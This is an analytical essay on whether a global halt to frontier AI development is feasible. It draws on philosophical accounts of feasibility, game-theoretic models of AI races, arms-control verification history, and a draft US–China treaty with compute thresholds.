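# Is a global halt to AI becoming infeasible, and can action now keep it feasible?

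## What it means to call a global AI halt feasible

A global AI halt is an internationally agreed and enforced stop to raising the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. People would keep using existing systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a halt, led jointly by the United States and China, until developers can safely go further, which could take decades. A pause is a halt that is intended from the start to be temporary, ending after a set time or once some condition is met. By this definition, Scher and colleagues propose a pause with no set end date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race,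 stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that most proposals to limit AI include an end of some sort, because broad restrictions also give up the benefits of further development. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

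People want a halt mainly because they fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive work, before anyone knows how to control it. Scher and colleagues argue that today's training methods do not reliably produce systems that share human aims, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would plausibly cause human extinction. They add that people who doubt this might still support a halt because of mass unemployment, misuse or geopolitical instability. A person can also support having the option of a halt without being convinced that one is needed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time",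 and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or stop it for a while (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Having the option of a halt means being able to carry one out, so whether the option exists is a question of feasibility. People who call a halt infeasible can mean that it will not happen, that its drawbacks are too great, or that nobody could bring it about. Southwood's survey of the philosophical literature, *The feasibility issue*, explains why the first two are poor readings. Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, yet it could. A proposal with serious drawbacks may still be the best choice if every alternative is worse, so such drawbacks alone do not make it infeasible. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement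 would burden industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. Those are reasons to think twice about the agreement, but they do not show that governments are unable to carry it out.

### An agent, an outcome, and the circumstances

Philosophers paid little attention to the concept of feasibility until 2012, when Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith published *Political Feasibility*. Together and separately, they developed the account that much of the later literature refines or attacks. At its core, as Gilabert puts it in *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), an agent A has the power to produce an outcome O in circumstances C if and only if A is able to try and O would come about if A tried. Philosophers call this a conditional account because it concerns what would happen if the agent made the attempt.

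The question "is a halt feasible?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the missing details, including who would act. Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* gives the example of North Korean emigration. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions that keep people from leaving, but not very feasible for Australia to take those people in, because Kim would have to act first. The two answers are compatible because they are about different agents.

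The condition about trying keeps a refusal from counting as an inability. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, borrows a case from the philosopher David Estlund in which nothing anyone could do would induce a lecturer to dance like a chicken in front of the students. The dance has almost no chance of happening, yet it is plainly feasible, since the lecturer would succeed if they tried. Similarly, even an excellent forecast that governments will not agree to a halt does not show that a halt is infeasible. That requires showing that the governments would fail if they tried, or that they are unable to try.

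Gilabert's schema allows for agents who are unable even to try. A man with a severe fear of spiders could easily brush one off the table if he decided to, but his phobia may stop him from deciding to. Gilabert therefore splits an outcome into the agent's deciding, the agent's acting, and the action's having the desired consequences, and an attempt can fail at each stage. For example, workers who want a raise have to decide to strike, then begin the strike and keep it up for as long as it takes. The strike then has to get the managers to grant the raise. The obstacles differ from worker to worker. John finds it hard to bargain boldly with management, while Maria is tempted to free-ride by leaving the striking to others, so improving John's negotiating skills would not address Maria's temptation.

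Arguments about a halt often fail to separate three things: deciding, acting and the consequence. Deciding means that governments agree to a halt and stay committed to it. Acting means that they pass the laws, find the chips and admit inspectors, year after year. The consequence is that frontier capabilities stop rising, including in places nobody has inspected. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into force today, but they also say that the political will for it does not exist. They are therefore confident about the consequence and pessimistic about the deciding. A critic who expects secret data centres or better algorithms to defeat any treaty doubts the consequence, and even a surge of political will would not answer that doubt.

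### Yes or no, and how much

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed two tests of feasibility, quoted in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action only if doing so conflicts with no hard constraint. Under the scalar test, feasibility is a matter of degree, and one outcome is more feasible than another if the agent trying to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

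Hard constraints are limits that no agent can overcome, such as the laws of logic and physics. Gilabert's strikers cannot win every worker in the country a wage above the national average, however long they stay out. Soft constraints are obstacles that can change over time: institutions, economic interests, culture. They lower the odds without making success impossible. Labour activists will recruit fewer members where competitive individualism is rampant than where people have a tradition of solidarity, but they could reach high membership in either place. (The philosopher David Wiens objects to the distinction, on the ground that money, institutions and motivation also run out.)

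Lawford-Smith writes the two ideas as conditional probabilities. With the letters slightly changed, they are:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action *a* such that P(O | *a*) > 0

SF(O) = P(O | *a\**)

An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense, written BF(O), if at least one action open to some agent gives O a probability above zero. The degree to which O is feasible, written SF(O), is the probability of O given *a\**, the best action available to any agent. Using the best action keeps the measure from depending on half-hearted attempts. For example, the feasibility of breaking a window depends on the chance that it breaks when someone throws a brick at it, not when someone stares at it. To use an invented number, if the most promising joint action by Washington and Beijing would produce a lasting halt one time in five, a halt is feasible for them to degree 0.2.

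Lawford-Smith concedes that the binary test has to be easy to pass, because a strict version would rule out good outcomes that people might have reached, and that a weak version rules out little. A halt of AI development breaks no law of physics, so it passes the binary test, but people who call it infeasible usually mean that its probability is below some threshold. Stemplowska will not call an action feasible if success is merely possible. Someone with no medical training might repair a heart by extraordinary luck, but open-heart surgery is not feasible for that person. Stemplowska uses a threshold of 50 percent but is open to a higher or lower one. A halt with a 20 percent chance of success would be infeasible by that standard and feasible to a low degree by Gilabert's, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether a halt is feasible.

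Gilabert resists fixed thresholds because they hide the comparisons that people need in order to choose. Suppose the strikers could demand a 20 percent raise with a very low chance of getting it, or a 10 percent raise with a very high chance. Both are possible. Gilabert thinks workers in severe need have better reason to settle for 10, while gambling on 20 is less of a problem if they are fairly comfortable. Pacing is like the 10 percent raise, and a halt like the 20, only as far as a partial result helps. A smaller raise still buys food, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, slower progress towards it would be worth having mainly for what people did with the extra time. That could be worth a great deal if Amodei is right that the time would let safety work catch up.

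### Whose unwillingness counts

Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint like any other. The agent's own motivation is not a constraint, except in cases of very strong pathologies, because otherwise people could escape a duty by not feeling like doing it. The effort an action requires does not affect its feasibility either. If a husband could save his marriage only by staging his wife's favourite opera, which would take all his time and money, that option would be dreadful but still feasible. Betting everything on black at a casino takes no effort, but it is a less feasible way of doubling one's money than many others.

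The feasibility of a halt depends heavily on which agent would carry it out. For an AI company, the US government's reluctance is an obstacle. For the US government, the obstacle is the Chinese government's reluctance. If the two governments are considered as one agent, neither government's reluctance is an obstacle. Enlarging the agent therefore makes a halt more feasible even if nobody changes their mind. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, makes the point with American healthcare. Volunteers with day jobs who want reform face hostile voters, politicians and pressure groups. If the agent is Congress and the president, most of that opposition is no longer an obstacle, since they need only pass a bill and sign it.

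Gilabert seems to disagree with Lawford-Smith here. He says that Maria's tendency to free-ride, which is a fact about her own motivation, makes it less feasible for her to join the strike, though she remains able to join. By the same reasoning, a government's lack of political will would make a halt less feasible even for that government. Lawford-Smith's account is better for judging who is responsible, while Gilabert's is more useful to someone planning a campaign, who needs to know where it is likely to fail.

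To tell unwilling agents from unable ones, Stemplowska suggests asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to try, setting aside agents who refuse because they think the action is wrong. If one would, the agent is merely unwilling. Governments very probably pass this test, since it is easy to think of a threat or bargain that would get most of them to negotiate. But Stemplowska allows incentives that nobody can actually offer, such as immortality, so passing the test does not suggest that anyone will make governments an offer that works.

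### Feasibility over time

A claim that a global AI halt is feasible needs to specify a period, because agents can gain abilities they now lack. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a person who speaks no Portuguese and so cannot speak it this afternoon, but who can enrol in a class this afternoon and learn to speak it later. Philosophers call the abilities an agent has at a given time synchronic, and those it can acquire by exercising its present abilities diachronic. Some constraints are also temporary. A building project cannot exceed its budget or available workforce today, but those limits may not apply next year. Similarly, a halt may be infeasible this month but feasible over the next five years.

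*Pacing the Frontier* says that the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier are lacking today, and calls for work on them to start. Whether a halt is feasible now therefore depends on how readily we count abilities the world might acquire later, and Lawford-Smith is wary of counting them too readily. Every country could take steps now that would lead to global carbon neutrality if all the others took them too. Lawford-Smith does not want to call global carbon neutrality feasible for that reason alone, because that ignores the problem of getting the others to act. The remedy is to keep asking what is feasible for a particular agent, and to treat the rest of the world's likely behaviour as part of that agent's circumstances.

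Governments can also lose the ability to halt AI. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments in AI would make an agreement impossible to monitor, and that these become more likely the longer governments wait. If so, a halt that was once feasible could become infeasible without anyone having decided against it.

Gilabert takes two questions from the philosopher G. A. Cohen: "Can we move from here to there?" and "Can we stay there?" An arrangement is accessible if agents can get to it from where they are, and stable if it would probably last once they had. Lawford-Smith adds that stability always concerns some length of time, so a five-year pause might be stable even if a halt of several decades is not. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a reason to worry about stability even while every party complies. The stock of computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly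 broke the agreement in its fourth year would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that broke it in its first. Making a halt more accessible can also make it less stable. A halt without intrusive inspections would presumably be easier to sign, but with so little trust between Washington and Beijing, it would be harder to keep.

### "Ought implies can"

Much of the interest in feasibility comes from the principle in moral philosophy that "ought" implies "can", which means that an agent who is unable to do something has no duty to do it. If "can" means binary feasibility, the principle rules out duties that conflict with hard constraints, such as a duty today to make a halt take effect last year.

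It cancels much less than people often suppose. Low odds do not trigger it. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck in a single draw. It would be odd to say that you have a duty to draw that card, at odds of one in 52, but you certainly have a duty to try. Unwillingness does not trigger it either, as the chicken dance shows. Nor does the principle touch the judgment that a halt would be a good thing. Gilabert distinguishes evaluative judgments, on what agents ought to bring about if they could, from prescriptive ones, on what they ought to do under the constraints they actually face. A halt that is out of reach at present could still be the best outcome, and knowing this helps people rank the remaining options and notice steps that might bring it closer. (Gilabert argues that agents sometimes have a duty to take those steps,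 which he calls a dynamic duty.)

The principle also does not imply that whoever can bring about a halt should attempt one. Gilabert describes Celeste, a gifted party leader who could do more for justice than her likely successor if she performed at her best, but who has good reason to fear that long tenure in power will corrupt her. Although she can stay and succeed, she may do better to step down because she will probably fail. Similarly, a government might be able to keep a halt going for twenty years but have good reason to expect that its successors would abandon it after three, having given up the country's lead for very little. Spiekermann, in *Political Feasibility is Political*, would go further and stop using the principle to refute political theories, because it makes the obstacles look conceptual.

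### Who would be trying?

The table fills in the blanks for four possible agents. In each case the outcome is a worldwide halt and the circumstances are those of late 2026. The "hard" limits include those that apply only to a particular agent or only temporarily, as they do for Lawford-Smith.

| Agent | What trying would be | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | Stopping its own frontier work; urging rivals and governments to follow; helping to build tools for checking | It has no power to compel a rival or make law | Rivals' wish to lead; governments' reluctance; loss of investors |
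| One government (here the US) | Stopping frontier work at home; using export controls, sanctions and diplomacy abroad | It cannot write another state's laws | China's unwillingness; opposition from its own industry; a lead that Scher and colleagues put at about six months |
| The US and China together | Restricting training and research at home; letting each other check; pressing other states to join | They cannot use checking methods that nobody has built yet | Low trust; costs to industry; third countries that could catch up |
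| All states | Ratifying, enforcing at home and admitting inspectors, everywhere | The same limit on checking methods | Holdouts; cheating; no common body that decides for all |

A lab acting alone is like the woman in one of Lawford-Smith's examples, who is the only person living near a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. She can pick some of the grapes, but a cautious observer would put her chance of picking them all at close to zero, while a fruit-pickers' union with a free week would have a very high chance. If one lab stops, the others will go on, so a single lab's best action is probably to use its influence to get larger agents to act. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, takes a similar position. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it holds that democratic governments must set the rules and that private companies should not do so alone.

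A government has real power to act. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). Access to finished models is easier to cut off than research, but the episode shows that a state can make a leading lab withdraw its best products at short notice. A pause by one country might have only a limited effect, however. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a reason to think the gain could be larger. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they could also steal algorithms and models. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy or steal. This argument is sound, but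 it supports only a slower race, not a halt.

Together the two governments could do far more, provided that they can act as one agent. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. Stemplowska discusses another of Estlund's cases, in which a patient will die without an operation that needs two doctors, Slice to cut and Patch to stitch. Cutting without stitching would make the death agonising. Each doctor has good reason to think that the other will be out playing golf, and they cannot reach each other. Slice therefore has no reason to cut and Patch has none to turn up, so the patient dies, though together they could have saved him. Stemplowska concludes that saving him was not feasible for them, but would have been if they had been able to communicate. Washington and Beijing can communicate, so they are better placed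 than the doctors. But each lacks assurance that the other will do its part, which is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their plan to verification, the means by which the parties check on one another. Verification is easier because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

An agreement between two powers would leave out other countries, and without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest one to catch up, probably in a couple of years. But the condition in the last row may be stricter than a halt needs, since most states could not host frontier development even if they wanted to. Finke assumes an agreement among China and the members of NATO that leaves out some capable states at first, but thinks all the states that could host such work would likely end up signing. There are far fewer of those states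 than members of the United Nations, and they have governments that can make decisions.

Humanity as a whole may not be an agent that can try to do something. Stemplowska gives the example of everyone on Earth touching their own nose next Tuesday. This would certainly succeed if everyone tried, but it is not feasible, because nobody can decide it for everyone or tell them all in time.

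## The view that a global halt is already out of reach

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could make a halt work if they decided to. Many people disagree, including some who are equally afraid of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that people would probably lose control of AI systems if they let those systems improve themselves at full speed, but they call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". They argue that militaries want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium, and that with no way to check compliance, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. They put the likelihood that a treaty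 would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero", and conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible.

US officials often talk as if a race were a given. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026), who favours arms control with China, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if the country doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the US was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). That is a good objection to the US stopping alone, but in a global halt China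 would stop too.

### Competition between labs

Company leaders mostly make the narrower claim that no lab can slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Their reasoning works equally well for two labs. Each lab either goes at a baseline pace or races, which means taking resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets to AGI first. The winner receives A and the loser a smaller amount, B. A slow lab facing a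 racing one wins with probability x, which is less than half, and otherwise the odds are even. If either lab races, both pay a cost c for the added risk of disaster. With the invented numbers A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Lab 1's first:

| | Lab 2 goes slow | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 goes slow** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **Lab 1 races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

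Lab 1 does better by racing whatever Lab 2 does. It gets 7.4 instead of 6 if Lab 2 goes slow, and 5 instead of 2.6 if Lab 2 races. The same is true for Lab 2, so both race and each gets 5, though each would have gotten 6 if both had gone slow.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from racing is larger than c, though. Racing raises a lab's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever the other lab does, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2.4 here. It lowers the lab's payoff by c only if the other lab is going slow, because otherwise both lose c anyway. If c is 3, a lab that races against a slow rival gets 5.4, which is less than the 6 it would get by going slow, so if both are going slow, neither has a reason to race. But both racing is also stable, at 3 each, since a lab that slowed down alone would get 0.6. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both players prefer the same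 outcome, but each will choose it only if they expect the other to.

Several writers think the real race is closer to a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race exposes all of them to great-power war and loss of control over AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

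Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state should match its rival's pause if it considers the catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it considers the catastrophe at least about 8.9 times as bad, it should pause even if the rival races. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction would presumably rate it above both thresholds. But governments may not reason this way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Also, in both models someone still wins the prize when everyone slows down, so the models describe a slowdown better than a halt.

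For a single lab, competition is a soft constraint (an obstacle that can change), and a government can remove much of it. If Congress held every American lab to the same pace, none would lose ground to another American lab by complying. No authority has that power over both the United States and China, so a dilemma between them would be harder to escape.

But countries choose repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. In a second model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose their pace each round until one builds AGI, while both collect returns from ordinary AI. Each can threaten to race forever if the other races once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can keep both countries slow, provided that they earn more from ordinary AI when both go slow than when both race. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a defector, so the threat becomes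 less effective. This is probably the best formal argument that a halt is becoming infeasible, but it applies only if the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Distrust and inspection

Dodge and Hochberg's main objection is that China would sign a treaty and then break it. They argue that American institutions would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed them. They think Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control partly because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite as precedents the Soviet Union's poor record on arms treaties and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish. For the US government, China's expected cheating is a soft constraint that matters less the sooner others would catch it.

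*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that distrust alone doesn't explain why rivals fail to limit their weapons. The paper models a state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time without notice, they would detect cheating immediately, and the monitoring state could respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. So there would always be a deal that both preferred, however great the temptation to cheat.

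But inspectors may also learn where a missile would do the most damage, or whom to recruit as a spy. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating, but not so intrusive that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and find it in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

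Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed that the US would use what they learned to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit air forces because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Only inspections could have verified compliance, and Britain feared that these would expose how weak its defences were.

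Hendrycks and colleagues note that rivals could easily spot a giant American superintelligence project by satellite. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and it is hard to tell from outside which they are doing. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point about the models themselves. One model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and inspectors would notice no change in inventory. This makes limits on how people use AI hard to verify. A halt would let existing uses continue, so inspectors would only need to know whether a site was developing more capable AI. But to find out, they might have to look at a company's algorithms or a government's military work, so the trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably severe at present.

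Verification could become less intrusive. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. A few years later, negotiators settled on intrusive inspections of a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two countries signed the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty on that basis. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could similarly examine code on site and report only whether a facility is creating dangerous new models, though they admit this is speculative. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

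Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, trained models or engineering talent. This is hard to reconcile with their own proposal to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and expertise. A country can control its exports more easily than it can inspect a rival's data centres, but they also describe how export controls are evaded. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly misstated the destination of servers containing restricted chips. If chips are as hard to track as this suggests, their alternative to a treaty would also be hard to enforce.

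### Knowledge and money

Even perfect inspections would not erase what people already know. Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful uses. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Axios reports fears that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

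No one can make the world forget how to train a large model, which would be close to a hard constraint for someone who wanted to return to a world without that knowledge. A halt requires people not to take the next step, and they can do that without forgetting anything. Their knowledge still matters because it shortens the time a cheater would need. Iraq had kept the people who could rebuild its weapons programmes, so outsiders had to watch it more closely than they would a country starting from nothing. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that the more proficient a state is, the more transparency others need before they can rely on a deal. Knowledge is therefore a soft constraint on a halt, and the constraint tightens as the knowledge spreads.

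A great deal of money is at stake. Axios estimated in July 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth was in the same shares. Ferguson reports that companies may spend up to $9 trillion on AI infrastructure in five years. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules.

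On Lawford-Smith's account, an action can be expensive and still feasible, as staging an opera is. The lobbying, however, counts as a soft constraint on a reformer in Congress, because it lowers the reformer's chance of success. The size of the investment is also a weaker argument for racing than it seems. Ferguson notes that companies would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue a year to earn a reasonable return on $9 trillion, and doubts that they will get it. If Ferguson is right, investors could lose much of the money even without a halt.

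### "Can't" and "won't"

None of these arguments identifies a hard constraint on a halt. Much of the case rests on predictions that governments will choose to race. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that people's unwillingness to do something doesn't show that they can't do it. For example, a lecturer who won't dance like a chicken in front of a class is still able to.

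Estlund's more controversial claim is that people can be required to do things they can't bring themselves to do, or "can't will". In *The Relevance of Human Nature*, Southwood describes Bill, who dumps rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to stop, though he has no phobia, compulsion or illness. Estlund thinks Bill is still required to stop, because he would succeed if he tried, and his selfishness is a fault that doesn't remove the requirement. Similarly, some men may be unable to stand attending a business meeting with a woman, but that doesn't entitle them to exclude women.

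Gilabert replies that Bill is a poor example, because nothing shows that he is unable to will anything, and he is probably just unwilling. Phobias are better examples, but Estlund sets them aside and allows that they may cancel a requirement. Gilabert's deeper reply is that people who cannot form the intention to do something cannot do it intentionally. If a duty to act requires the ability to act intentionally, it also requires the ability to will the act. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues similarly about people who try in good faith to overcome their own motives and fail. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund maintains that people may be able to do things that they cannot bring themselves to do.

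A government that says it would race anyway may only mean that it will race as long as its rival does. Trump's remark about leading China is easy to read that way. Such a government has given no sign that it would refuse a halt that also bound its rival. Like the slow lab in the coordination game, it lacks assurance that its rival would stop too.

A government that would race even after its rival had stopped is like Bill. The US government can restrict its own labs, and nothing like a phobia prevents it. Trump signed a weaker version of the order on model reviews within two weeks of postponing it, which looks like ordinary political bargaining.

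Gilabert's point fits best where leaders want a halt but cannot get the state to go along. Roussel and colleagues note that countries are not single agents, and that a party facing an election every four years may favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interest. A president who sincerely tried to stop AI development but was defeated by Congress, the courts and the voters could reasonably claim that the country was unable to will it. But no government of a leading AI country has made that attempt, so it is too early to conclude that any is unable. Governments' motives can also change. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that domestic upheaval, including changes of leader, can open the way to arms control between adversaries.

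Even if governments are able to keep to a halt, whether they will still matters a great deal to someone drafting a treaty. Estlund says that an institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave is worthless, and his *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) defends very demanding standards only for principles of justice, not for practical proposals. Gilabert's party leader, Celeste, may do better to step down because she will probably fail. Dodge and Hochberg could similarly argue that Washington ought not to sign a halt because Beijing won't keep it. If their prediction is right, Washington has a good reason not to sign, but the prediction doesn't show that the two governments are unable to halt.

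### Whether calling a halt infeasible helps to make it so

Gilabert warns against "conservative realism", which means treating as fixed what people could change. With AI, the worry is that people who hear that everyone will race may race themselves. In the labs' game, a lab should go slow only if its confidence that the other will do so is greater than the gain from racing divided by the cost, c. With a gain of 2.4 and a cost of 3, it needs to be more than 80 percent confident. If pundits lowered both labs' confidence from 85 to 75 percent, both would start racing, though neither wanted a race. With a cost of 1, the game is a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab should race however confident it is, so what people say about the race makes no difference. People who think AI is such a dilemma can therefore consistently deny that predicting a race does harm, but people who think it is a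 coordination game cannot.

There is little direct evidence that beliefs about the race affect policy decisions. Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason for postponing the order on model reviews, so such beliefs may have influenced him. But Politico, cited by Ferguson, reported that he postponed it because David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, opposed it. Politicians can cite China to justify decisions they made for other reasons.

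The missile negotiations are better evidence. The first round failed because both sides thought inspections were too dangerous. By the second, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their military's objections were meant more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect the country. So exaggerated fears of inspections had helped block an agreement that was possible. But the Americans had also narrowed their demands by then, so it is hard to tell how much the change in Soviet thinking contributed.

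Iraq shows how such a belief can become impossible to correct. American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, the lack of evidence did not surprise them. Dodge and Hochberg's conviction that Beijing "intends to cheat" could have the same effect on officials who share it, because they would take a clean inspection only as a sign that China had hidden its work well.

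Some claims that a halt is infeasible may instead encourage governments to prepare for one. The employees who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* argued that governments should prepare to slow down together because slowing down alone is difficult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped with the petition's wording and told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

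## The view that a halt is possible now and should not wait

Other people who fear superintelligence think governments already have the means to stop its development and should do so at once. The most detailed plan is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the draft's fifteen articles.

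Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave the underlying reason in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. A talk by Scher (2025), *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill its owner too. The race models described above assume that the winner collects a prize. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there is no prize, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race even if its rival did. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since societies go to great lengths to avoid far smaller risks from nuclear power.

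### What the draft contains

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any council decision, and either could veto the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other states would join later, and only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has an awkward diplomatic status, so the plan is to copy an existing arrangement in which Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

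The draft limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out. The table gives the three thresholds and how long each of two groups of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take to reach them at full speed.

| Threshold | Rule above it | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval and accept monitoring | About a week | Under two minutes |
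| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that predate the agreement | About ten weeks | About 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all, apart from special exceptions | About two years | Under three hours |

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. The 10²³ rule exists because companies have already released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many older models. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications, which take many chips.

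These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. One reader told MIRI that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's law sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. The team replied that it had focused on safety, not on what regulators would accept. It also assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that better algorithms would get more capability out of the same compute in that time. It admits that any such limit is a gamble, because nobody knows whether 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a superintelligence.

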